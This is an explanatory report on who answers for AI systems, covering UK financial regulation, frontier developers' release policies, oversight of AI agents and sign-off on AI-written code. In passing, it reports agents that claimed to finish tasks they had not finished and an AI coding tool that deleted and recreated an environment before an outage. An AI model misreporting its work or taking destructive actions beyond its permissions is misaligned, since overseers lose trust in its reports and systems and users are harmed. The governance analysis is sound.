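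The guidance may not give managers the clarity they wanted. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Examples help managers whose cases resemble them, but they help less when a tool is new, which is when managers most need to know how far to go.

On 24 November the FCA added expectations for AI agents that act for customers. It reminded firms that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. Technology companies could come under financial regulation if their products arrange borrowing, make payments easier or make investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A developer that expected its customers to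 bear all the regulatory responsibility might then need accountable managers of its own.

The FCA has proposed that firms only notify it of some senior appointments that now need its approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers warned this could let unsuitable people in. Those managers would still have to answer for failures, but nobody outside the firm would have checked beforehand that they were fit for the job.

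### A tool that fails one case in twenty

Addleshaw Goddard test the "reasonable steps" duty on an invented case. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers have warned her that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases because of limits in the technology that nobody can yet fix, and the firm has put imperfect safeguards in place. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95 per cent of cases the customer gets the same decision as before, only faster. In the other 5 per cent the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

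The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the question open under the current rules. The regulators look at whether conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. The manager deliberately approved the tool, but she did not intend the failures.

With 10,000 customers a month, 9,500 would hear four weeks sooner and 500 would suffer serious harm. We cannot judge from those figures alone whether she acted reasonably, because she did not have them when she approved the tool. Much depends on how many cases the pilot covered. With only 20 cases, there was a 36 per cent chance of seeing no failures, even if the true failure rate was 5 per cent. A pilot of 300 cases would have shown about 15 failures. A manager who hears that a tool "tested well" should therefore ask how many cases the test included and whether they resembled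 the difficult ones.

Her conduct after approval matters at least as much. Suppose the tool handles 500 cases each working day and gets 25 wrong, and staff recheck a random 60. Even if staff recognise only 40 per cent of the failures they see, they have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one within three days. A manager who investigated and paused the tool then would have exposed about 75 customers to harm, while one who waited three months for complaints to build up would have exposed about 1,500. Both approved the same tool on the same evidence, but the second would find it much harder to show that she took reasonable steps.

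She should also find out who the 5 per cent are. If most of them have irregular incomes, she could send those applications to staff and keep the faster service for everyone else. If she kept running the tool on all customers after learning this, she would be making a new decision, and she could no longer use the pilot to defend it.

Even if she is not to blame, the 500 customers need someone who can explain the failures and put them right. The regime mainly punishes managers who fall short. An oversight record can add a duty to answer for harm she was not to blame for, like the responsibility Kiener thinks people can accept in advance.

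### Answering for the process or checking each output

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned how much firms should rely on a "human in the loop". *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that they thought human checks on individual outputs were inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. Financial institutions should assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have before the technology arrived.

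In the hiring case, a reviewer who opens the nurse's file sees "no licence found" and can correct that file, but correcting files one by one doesn't fix the underlying fault. An owner responsible for the whole process can notice that every application with an upload gets the same message and order Firm A's engineers to repair the text reader.

Practitioners have similar doubts. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a February meeting where members of a forum on AI in finance discussed whether a human in the loop would still be enough as systems grew more complex. One thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs. Others pointed out that suppliers often change their models at short notice. The minutes record individual opinions, not the policy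 of the Bank or of the members' employers.

But controls over a whole process can act slowly or stop more than they should. Some members of the forum worried that using an emergency switch to shut down a faulty system might also block payments. Firms also need time to notice a pattern. Suppose Employer B receives 30 applications with scanned documents each day, and its head of recruitment reads a report on the tool every Friday. The tool could misread 150 applications before anyone with the power to stop it learns of the problem.

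A recruiter who opens all 30 files each day would protect those applicants, but this would take an hour and a half a day, or 375 hours over 250 working days. An engineer might repair the fault in a week. Employer B needs the recruiter to keep checking files until then, and the owner to make sure the repair gets done.

The checks also give the owner information. Without a random sample of hidden applications, the head of recruitment might never hear about a mistake that applicants cannot see. It is therefore sensible to keep both the checks and the owner, who decides which outputs people check and answers for that choice. Individual checks are most justified for decisions that are serious and hard to reverse. The officials object mainly to firms that treat such a check as sufficient.

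### Who decides on release at the frontier developers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop some of the most capable AI models. Their safety policies describe who decides whether such a model is safe enough to release. The companies revise these policies often, so the date of each version matters.

| Company and version | Who decides | Who may overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, together | The policy required them to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but not to get their approval |
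| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board may reverse a decision; its Safety and Security Committee may halt a release |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 2 (February 2025) | Internal governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council | The framework named no individual or body for this |

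Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was the closest of these to a single person accountable for safety. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer approved decisions about training and releasing models, oversaw the policy, received reports of breaches and had to notify the board of serious ones. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, selects some of the board's members. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and a safety roadmap.

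OpenAI's framework clearly gave its chief executive the final decision among executives. If the advisory group recommended against a release, the chief executive could still accept the remaining risk and approve it. The committee can check this decision by halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI confirmed that power in an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general.

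A chief executive has the authority to stop a release, but also has the strongest commercial reasons not to. The board's check on that person therefore depends on what it is told and whether it can enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The case shows that a board's formal power can be much greater than its practical power, although the dispute was not about whether to release a particular model.

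Google DeepMind's framework relied on councils, which can bring together more expertise than any one executive has. But outsiders could not tell from the framework which person would have to explain a bad decision. The company may well assign that responsibility internally.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, took a different approach in its 2025 risk management framework. It planned to designate a "risk owner" for each of several areas, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This makes it harder for a specialist danger to get lost among the duties of a busy chief executive. But an owner for cyberattacks can only warn about a launch unless the company also lets that person delay it. Someone still has to decide what to do if one risk owner is satisfied and another is not.

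### What governments ask of these companies

Four public texts deal with responsibility inside frontier developers, and they differ considerably in how much they ask for.

| Text | Status | Provision on internal responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (May 2024) | Voluntary; 16 companies signed at first | Develop and review internal accountability frameworks; assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
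| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, Commitment 8 (July 2025) | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Define who oversees, owns, monitors and gives assurance about severe risks, at every level of the company |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Large developers publish a framework that covers internal governance, and follow it |
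| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | A bill at that stage; the governor signed the Act that December after agreeing changes | Designate senior personnel responsible for compliance with the safety protocol |

A company could keep the Seoul commitment by giving the job to a committee. California's law also leaves the choice of structure to the developer, but a large developer can face penalties if it fails to follow its own published framework. This makes a specific framework more useful to the public and riskier for the company. For example, "our chief executive signs every release decision" is easier to check, and easier to break, than "appropriate leaders review significant risks".

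The changes that New York's governor agreed to brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, which does not require a named post. The earlier June 2025 wording came close to legally requiring an accountable owner. However, the person responsible for compliance with a protocol need not be the one who decides on release, and "senior personnel" can be several people.

The EU code is the most detailed. A company can satisfy the code's measure on responsibilities by giving ownership of severe risks to executives who also run the activities that create them, such as research or product development. Those executives then assign narrower responsibilities to the managers below them. At least one other executive, who does not run those activities, supports and monitors the work. A board committee or another independent body oversees the work, and someone such as the head of internal audit examines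 whether the arrangements are adequate.

This separates two jobs that one person would find hard to combine. The head of research can change how the company builds a model, but may be too attached to it to notice a weakness. A chief risk officer is less attached to the model but has less control over the engineers. Firm A is far too small to need the whole structure, but it could copy the main idea by making its head of product responsible for the tool's errors and having its head of quality report the trial results directly to the chief executive.

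### What one name can and cannot change

The main argument for naming a single owner is that it ends diffusion of responsibility. The head of product cannot assume, as a committee member can, that somebody else has read the trial report. She also has a personal reason to delay a weak tool, which may help her stand up to a sales director with a deadline.

There is limited evidence that this makes people more careful. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, most senior managers thought the regime had improved behaviour in their industry. But they were giving their opinion to their own regulator, and the survey could not show how they would have behaved without the rules. The experiments on accountability and automation bias gave mixed results.

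A named owner may also become a scapegoat. If the head of product cannot delay a release or pay for a repair, naming her moves the moral crumple zone from the reviewers to a more senior employee who also lacks control. When Employer B tests whether she can suspend the tool, it could also ask her to approve a small repair without consulting anyone else.

The effect on candour is harder to prevent. An owner who can be punished for known defects has a reason to keep bad news out of writing, and engineers who like her may want to protect her. One remedy is to hold her responsible for failing to ask about defects, so that she gains nothing from ignorance. Staff also need protection when they report problems. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, while the EU code discourages retaliation as part of a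 healthy risk culture. These measures help engineers more than the owner, who still knows that an honest note about a defect may be used as evidence against her.

Naming an accountable person also doesn't change how the company makes money. If a rushed launch is worth £2 million to Firm A and the worst outcome is that it has to replace its head of product, the next head of product will face the same pressure. In the TSB case, the regulators fined the bank £48.65 million for the failed move, about 600 times what its former chief information officer later paid. Unlike a penalty on the accountable owner alone, a penalty on the company gives its directors a reason to listen when she wants to delay a release.

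## Oversight roles for AI agents and AI-written code

An accountable owner can postpone a release because it is a single decision on a known date, but an AI agent may act hundreds of times between human checks. Suppose Firm A adds an agent that schedules interviews. It reads recruiters' calendars, offers times to applicants, books rooms, sends reminders, and cancels an interview if the applicant doesn't reply. With 60 interviews a day and about 20 actions for each, it takes about 1,200 actions a day. A recruiter who spent 30 seconds approving each action would need about ten hours, as long as arranging the interviews herself at ten minutes each.

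Approving everything would therefore defeat the purpose of having an agent. The overseer has four other tasks instead:

- setting limits before the agent starts, such as no more than one message to applicants every two minutes
- approving selected actions, such as cancellations
- watching totals, such as the share of applicants who lose their interviews
- stopping the agent when something goes wrong

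The limits also make the agent easier to stop in time. Suppose a fault makes it send wrong interview times, and the head of recruitment needs ten minutes to shut it down. At three messages a minute, it would send 30 more in that time, but the limit would reduce that to about five.

### What the Bank of England has heard and said

Breeden (2026), of the Bank of England, takes a similar view of approvals in finance. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, she said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She added that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents, and that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

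Breeden's examples were shopping and trading. Shoppers have mostly used agents for recommendations and still make the payment themselves, but companies are working to automate that step. Regulators then have to decide how a customer can consent to many purchases at once and who pays for a wrong one. In trading, she raised the possibility of "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. An overseer at one bank could not do this because she can stop only that bank's agents.

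Banks and insurers had raised the same problem at three roundtables in late 2025. According to the Bank of England's summary, published in February 2026, the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted risk managers to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Most did not yet want detailed rules on AI. Firms have a financial interest in needing fewer approvals, but the ten hours of approvals at Employer B suggest that their concern has some merit.

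### Oversight before the agent acts

If the overseer can't approve each action, most of her influence has to come earlier. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that she should write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which might look like this for the scheduling agent:

- Purposes: arrange each interview within five working days.
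- Authorisation boundaries: the agent may offer times and book rooms, but may not reject anyone.
- Considerations: applicants who work nights should have the same chance of an interview as everyone else.
- Escalation triggers: the agent hands over to a recruiter if an applicant mentions a disability, or if it is about to cancel more than ten interviews in a day.

After the agent runs, the overseer inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She has to inspect patterns as well as single actions, because individually reasonable actions can add up to an unreasonable result. In the paper's main example, an AI secretary declines meetings for a research leader. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision.

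The same could happen at Employer B. Suppose the agent cancels an interview if the applicant hasn't replied within 24 hours. In one week it invites 300 people and cancels 30 interviews. Every cancellation follows the rule, and at six a day the total stays below the trigger. But 75 of the 300 applicants work nights, and 18 of the cancellations are theirs. They lose 24 per cent of their interviews, compared with about 5 per cent for everyone else. A recruiter approving cancellations one at a time would probably not notice this, but a weekly table would make it obvious. Employer B could then extend the deadline to three days.

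#### Is that enough to make someone responsible?

Baum and colleagues think that setting and revising the agenda settles who must answer for the agent. Their argument has three steps:

1. A person's role gives her a duty to guard against certain harms.
2. If she uses an agent in that role, she fulfils the duty by setting the agenda, inspecting the results and revising it.
3. She therefore had an opportunity to take precautions, so she must answer for harms within the scope of her role, even those she could not have foreseen.

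Answering here means giving reasons, as in Kiener's earlier work on accepting responsibility. The overseer is to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. If the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda because of its design, the developer must answer for that. The overseer and the developer can both be fully answerable for the same harm, since one's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

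The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected to this kind of view because he thinks a person can answer for a harm only if she had a chance, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that taking precautions beforehand is a way of responding to those reasons. A recruiter who sets a longer deadline for night workers has responded to the risk of excluding them, whether or not she foresees which nurse will miss a message.

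This reply is convincing for someone who really sets the agenda. It does not help much if Employer B gives a recruiter an agent with Firm A's default settings and she cannot change the 24-hour deadline. She could not take that precaution, so by the argument's own logic the person who must answer for the deadline is whoever could have changed it, not the recruiter.

The account is also limited to a single person who directs one or more agents. It leaves out cases where several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge, and both are true of Employer B. Baum and colleagues concede that an organisation could turn agendas and inspections into "oversight theatre", with complete paperwork and no real control. The account builds on the same researchers' earlier work, so it is not independent support for their view of oversight and responsibility.

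Baum and colleagues think organisations should postpone high-risk uses of AI agents if developers cannot yet build agents that follow an agenda and allow proper inspection. This standard is demanding, but a developer can test a particular agent against it. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found 11 kinds of failure in live agents, including agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. An overseer who inspected only the agent's reports would miss that failure, so Employer B should compare those reports with the actual calendars.

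### Singapore's framework

Singapore has published more practical guidance. The government launched the first version of its framework in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)'s *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), followed in May and includes feedback from more than 60 companies. Some of its advice appeared earlier in a 2023 OpenAI paper on governing agentic AI systems, which recommended limiting what agents can do, requiring approval for some actions, monitoring agents automatically and keeping the ability to interrupt them.

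#### Who is responsible for what

IMDA suggests dividing responsibilities inside an organisation among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data the agents can access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the policies and report problems. For agents from outside suppliers, IMDA advises organisations to define each party's duties in the contract. If the supplier won't provide enough information or control, the organisation should limit what the agent does or find an alternative.

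The four groups don't identify an accountable owner, but one of IMDA's case studies does. PwC Singapore uses agents to draft parts of internal reports, and a "use case owner" remains accountable for using them responsibly and ensuring suitable human oversight. Elsewhere, IMDA recommends linking every agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Linking an agent to a department or a supervising agent makes it easier to trace but doesn't identify a person who must answer for it, so Employer B should add a name or post in those cases.

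#### Which actions need approval

IMDA recommends human approval at significant "checkpoints". These include high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments or permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database it doesn't normally use. Users can also set their own checkpoints, such as purchases above a certain price. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For risky actions, the organisation can require the approver to write down a reason.

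X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. It trains recruiters to watch for cases that its agents may misjudge, such as unusual career paths. This is close to what Employer B needs, but IMDA's description includes no figures on how often recruiters catch such mistakes.

Dayos, which automates office work, divided its own IT requests more finely. It scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer decides. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

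#### Checking the people who approve

IMDA also advises organisations to audit their overseers. Very short response times or a low override rate (the share of proposals that people reject or change) may mean that overseers approve everything out of habit, but neither is proof on its own. If the agent makes two bad proposals in every 100, an attentive recruiter should reject about two. A recruiter who rejects only one in 200 might be careless, or the agent might have improved. Employer B can find out which by adding some deliberately wrong proposals, as in the "forced error" mode that AESIA recommends.

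An approval can also remain in force after the reason for it has gone. In Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can become permanent. CodeBuddy prompts the user again if a later version of an approved command looks suspicious. Employer B might similarly let approval for a batch of cancellations expire at the end of the day.

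### A decision-rights register

In *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, the consultant Coney recommends that investment firms keep a decision-rights register, a table that states who may decide what when an agent is involved. Coney points out that a policy can repeatedly require human oversight without identifying who should provide it or what that person should check. The register should show whether a named person owned a decision and whether there is a record of the decision.

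The version below lists who permits each kind of action, who reviews it and what the system logs. Its three rows follow Dayos's division of actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need approval and those it may not take.

| Kind of action | Who permits it | Who reviews it | What the system logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, book or move an interview in a recruiter's free hours | Head of recruitment, in advance | A recruiter compares 20 bookings a week with the calendars | Times offered, the applicant's reply, the agent's version and settings |
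| Cancel an interview because the applicant has not replied | The recruiter on duty, case by case | The same recruiter before the message goes out; the head of recruitment checks weekly totals, including for night workers | Messages sent, the agent's reason, the recruiter's decision and how long it took |
| Reply to a request for a disability adjustment | Nobody may permit the agent to do this; the recruiter on duty replies | Head of recruitment, on the same day, if the agent tries | The request, the time of the handover, the recruiter's name, any blocked attempt |

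Checking six cancellations a day at three minutes each takes 18 minutes, and the weekly sample takes an hour. That is about two and a half hours a week, compared with 50 hours for approving every action. Employer B accepts that most bookings get no human check. This is reasonable because a recruiter can usually correct a wrong booking if somebody notices it before the interview.

The register works best if the software enforces it. IMDA prefers access controls to written instructions, which an agent may not follow. If Firm A only instructs the agent not to discuss disability adjustments, the agent might still do so. If the software limits the agent to six fixed messages, none about adjustments, the agent cannot discuss them, and a recruiter has to send any other message.

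### Who signs for AI-written code?

Firm A also has to oversee agents in its own work, because AI now writes much of the code in software development. An agent can write a thousand lines in about an hour. Two well-known rules require a human to approve such code, but they put the burden on different people.

#### The Linux kernel

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on servers and phones, add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, prohibits AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally make the certification.

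According to the Linux kernel documentation, the human who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line should name the AI agent and the model version.

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the rules grew out of a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025 and took effect with Linux 7.0. Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for them, promised to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it. A maintainer often can't tell whether a contributor read the code, or even whether they used AI. The sign-off covers the right to submit the code, not whether it works, so the duty to review every line is the more important safeguard. A contributor who follows it can submit AI-written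 code only as fast as they can review it.

#### Amazon

After a series of outages, Amazon decided to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. In March 2026, its website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. Fortune (2026) reports that customers could not check out or see prices, and that Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents", listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and noted that safeguards for new uses of the technology were not yet fully established.

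Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon called its review of the website's availability "part of normal business", according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

Public accounts don't establish whether, or how much, AI-written code contributed to the six-hour outage. Amazon's cloud business had a separate 13-hour outage in December 2025 after its AI tool Kiro deleted and recreated a coding environment, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*. Amazon disputes that AI-generated code caused its outages and blames user error and badly configured access controls, according to ThreatCluster's *Amazon Faces Outages Linked to AI-Generated Code Changes* (2026).

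If access controls were the problem, a rule requiring sign-off on code may not address it. The tool can delete an environment directly, so an engineer who reviews code might not see the deletion before it happens. Denying the tool permission to delete anything important without approval would be a better safeguard. Amazon probably needs both this restriction and code sign-off.

### Can a reviewer answer for code she has not read?

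Suppose five junior engineers at Firm A each submit 1,000 lines of AI-written code a day. Their senior colleague can carefully read 300 lines an hour, so reading all 5,000 would take nearly 17 hours. If she has three hours, she reads 900 lines, or 18 per cent. If she signs off on everything, her signature covers 4,100 lines that she has not read.

Senior engineers have always answered for some code they never read, but they could usually rely on its author to understand and explain it. If the AI tool writes the code and a junior engineer submits it unread, nobody at Firm A understands it. IMDA warns that people who have agents write code for them may lack the expertise to review it. Having the tool explain every line does not solve the problem, because someone must still read the explanations. Baum and colleagues argue more generally that a million justifications from an agent do not amount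 to oversight if no human can read them, even when every one is correct.

The senior engineer can still be responsible for how code gets into the product. She might read every change that affects scores, rejections or applicants' personal data, and require tests for the rest. Firm A could then release each change to one customer first and keep the previous version ready to restore. She would answer for her choice of what to read and for ignoring a failed test, but not for missing an error in a line that Firm A gave her no time to read.

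Tests can omit the same cases that the code fails to handle, as Firm A's did when its testers used only typed applications. This is more likely if the AI tool writes both the code and the tests. Someone who did not write the code should therefore supply some of the test cases, preferably from real applications.

Firm A also has to decide what a signature means. "Approved by senior engineer" suggests that the engineer read everything, and could make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. "Read all changes to scoring; checked test results for the rest" is more accurate and shows the head of product how much code nobody has read. If that is too much unread code, the head of product can hire another reviewer or limit how much code the team submits.

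### Dividing responsibility by contribution, knowledge and control

Neither the senior engineer nor Employer B's recruiters control the AI model behind their tools. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that regulation too often assumes that the firm using a system both understands and controls its risks. They propose that regulators allocate responsibility according to what each party contributed to a risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The regulated firm using the system would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would be accountable for their part.

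A firm could not avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for doing so.

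In the night workers' case, Firm A set the default 24-hour deadline but may not have known how many of Employer B's applicants worked nights. Employer B knew this from their applications and could have changed the deadline. Firm A could have prevented the harm with a warning when cancellations fell mainly on one group, and Employer B could have prevented it by checking the weekly totals. The model supplier knew nothing about the deadline and had no control over it. Employer B would therefore answer first to the applicants, and Firm A would answer for the poor default and the missing warning.

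The four factors do not always point to the same party, and Reed and colleagues do not say how to weigh them. For example, if Employer B knew about the night workers but only Firm A could change the deadline, knowledge would point to Employer B and control to Firm A. Microsoft funded the research and has reasons both to support and to oppose the proposal, which would add duties for suppliers like Microsoft but leave the main responsibility with their customers.

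Regulators could impose requirements on suppliers through their contracts with regulated firms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already requires firms that outsource important functions to make sure their suppliers disclose developments that could affect the service. Regulators could also supervise the most important suppliers directly, though foreign governments may object.

Reed and colleagues suggest judging an agent, for now, by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Courts could apply this standard fairly easily because they already know how to assess human work. The standard takes less account of scale, since a bad default in Firm A's agent could cancel interviews at every customer on the same day, while a careless recruiter can do so at only one employer.

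## Whether keeping these records changes what developers do

Suppose Firm A's product manager spends two days writing the oversight record for the ranking tool. This work could be useful in three ways. While writing, she may notice that nobody has tested scanned documents. Employer B or a regulator may later read the record and challenge an entry. If the nurse complains, a court may use it to establish who knew what.

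One effect can occur without the others. A private note might remind the product manager to test scans, but no regulator would see it. A court might decide the case using a log that nobody opened before the trial and that never improved the tool.

### How record-keeping changes work

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which looks at what happens inside organisations, distinguishes records *about* a system from records *from* it. Records about a system cover how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and include risk assessments and training manuals. Records from a system, such as logs, cover what the system and its users did.

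Firm A's oversight record describes the tool, while Employer B's log of reviewers' decisions comes from its use. If the oversight record states that reviewers spend three minutes on each file but the log shows that they spend 40 seconds, someone has to compare the two to find the problem.

"Accountability capture" means reorganising work so that it produces the records an accountability scheme needs, along with the side effects of doing so. The idea comes from Philip Agre, who described in 1993 how companies rearrange work so that computers can track it. At Employer B, his five stages might look like this:

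1. Analysis: managers study what the reviewers do.
2. Articulation: they divide the work into units that software can count, such as "open file" and "restore applicant".
3. Imposition: they require reviewers to work in those units.
4. Instrumentation: they install the logging, and reviewers adapt to it.
5. Elaboration: managers analyse the logs, combine them with other data and adjust the rules.

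A reviewer who phones an applicant to ask about a missing licence is doing her job well. If the software has no button for phone calls, the log shows only ten minutes in which she restored no applicants. She may stop phoning, which would make the record look better but the oversight worse.

Chappidi and colleagues give the example of office attendance. When employers started tracking how often staff swiped their entry cards, some employees swiped in, stayed briefly and left. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

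To see how common such effects are, the researchers surveyed 100 people from 21 countries and many industries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems.

| What participants reported about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It records information about the system automatically | 87% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
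| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
| It has to record information that it would prefer not to | 16% |
| Outsiders had queried or challenged its records | 11% |

Of the 58 people who reported a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive. One wrote that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". Others said colleagues became less active or depressed, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". In one case, staff made "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (performance targets), then changed it back after the audit.

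Internal and external demands for records can conflict. A firm's engineers may want detailed notes on defects so that they can fix them, while its managers may worry that the notes could leak to a competitor or help a claimant. A regulator may want information that the firm has no other use for. Because most organisations already keep records for their own purposes, they may meet a new legal duty by reusing those records. For example, an employer could present a log designed to measure reviewers' speed as proof of careful oversight.

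The survey relied on what participants said about their own employers, and most participants had five years' experience or less. They reported improvements in efficiency, staff wellbeing and compliance, but nobody checked whether any system became safer. The survey is therefore better evidence that record-keeping changes how people work than that it improves the systems they build.

### Do documents help engineers notice problems?

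Some recent studies have tested ways to make developers think harder about harm. In one 2026 study, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, teams listed the possible effects of an AI system, some with help from an AI tool. For a medical system, the tool helped teams find 22 per cent more effects but did not improve the quality of their work. For a chatbot companion, it improved quality, and teams that used it also felt less anxious. That drop in anxiety is less welcome if a team has listed the risks without dealing with them.

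Developers who tried the reflection tool in *PerspectiveCoach* (2026) rated it 4.74 out of 5 on average for helping them consider other perspectives. The rating does not measure whether they designed anything differently.

An older experiment comes closer to testing whether a document makes engineers notice a problem. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a facial recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". Everyone received 171 photographs, of which 71 per cent appeared to show men and 89 per cent white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) had proposed this standard document to accompany AI training data, partly to reduce unwanted bias. All the engineers thought aloud for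 about 25 minutes while they worked.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet (64 per cent) raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one (33 per cent). The groups were small, and if the datasheet had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15 per cent of the time.

The datasheet also contained some of the answers, since it stated that the photographs were mostly of white men. However, engineers sometimes recognised a problem while reading purely technical entries, such as how the photographs had been selected. The experiment took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so participants may already have been thinking about bias in policing.

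Twelve engineers had raised no problem while working, but 11 of them named one in the interview that followed, four before Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. They could recognise a problem but hadn't treated it as part of the task. Asking Firm A's engineers a direct question, such as "Which applicants might this tool misread?", might therefore achieve more than giving them another page of background. Boyd warns that people may answer a routine question with a habitual "no", and suggests asking at irregular intervals.

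One engineer took the datasheet's existence as a sign that others had probably discussed some of the concerns already, but still read it critically. Another joked through most of it, then reached an entry stating that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs and said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." An honest entry in an oversight record, such as "not tested with scanned documents", might make a recruiter at Employer B uncomfortable too.

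Boyd tested whether reading a document helps engineers. There is less evidence about how writing one affects them. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who answered questions from the datasheet. Their existing documentation was "largely ad hoc and myopic". *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites an interview study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented, so a writer can leave out information the reader needs.

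That paper's title suggests having a language model write the document, which could fill the gaps. But if Firm A's product manager only approves the text, she may never ask herself about scans.

### How much developers fill in

The most common of these documents is the model card, a short description of an AI model's purpose, performance and limits. Developers usually publish it with the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

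Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to convert information about 97,940 Hugging Face models into standard records. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 (0.22 per cent) had one that went beyond placeholder text. About 17 per cent listed technical limitations and 10 per cent had a safety-risk assessment. None had an entry for intended use.

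That last figure cannot be a fair measure of what developers wrote. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards, including the one for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The software probably missed information that developers wrote as ordinary prose. The other low figures may understate what developers wrote for the same reason.

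*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of the cards and still found large gaps. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and how developers measured its performance. Many mentioned safety, bias and limitations, but few described them in depth.

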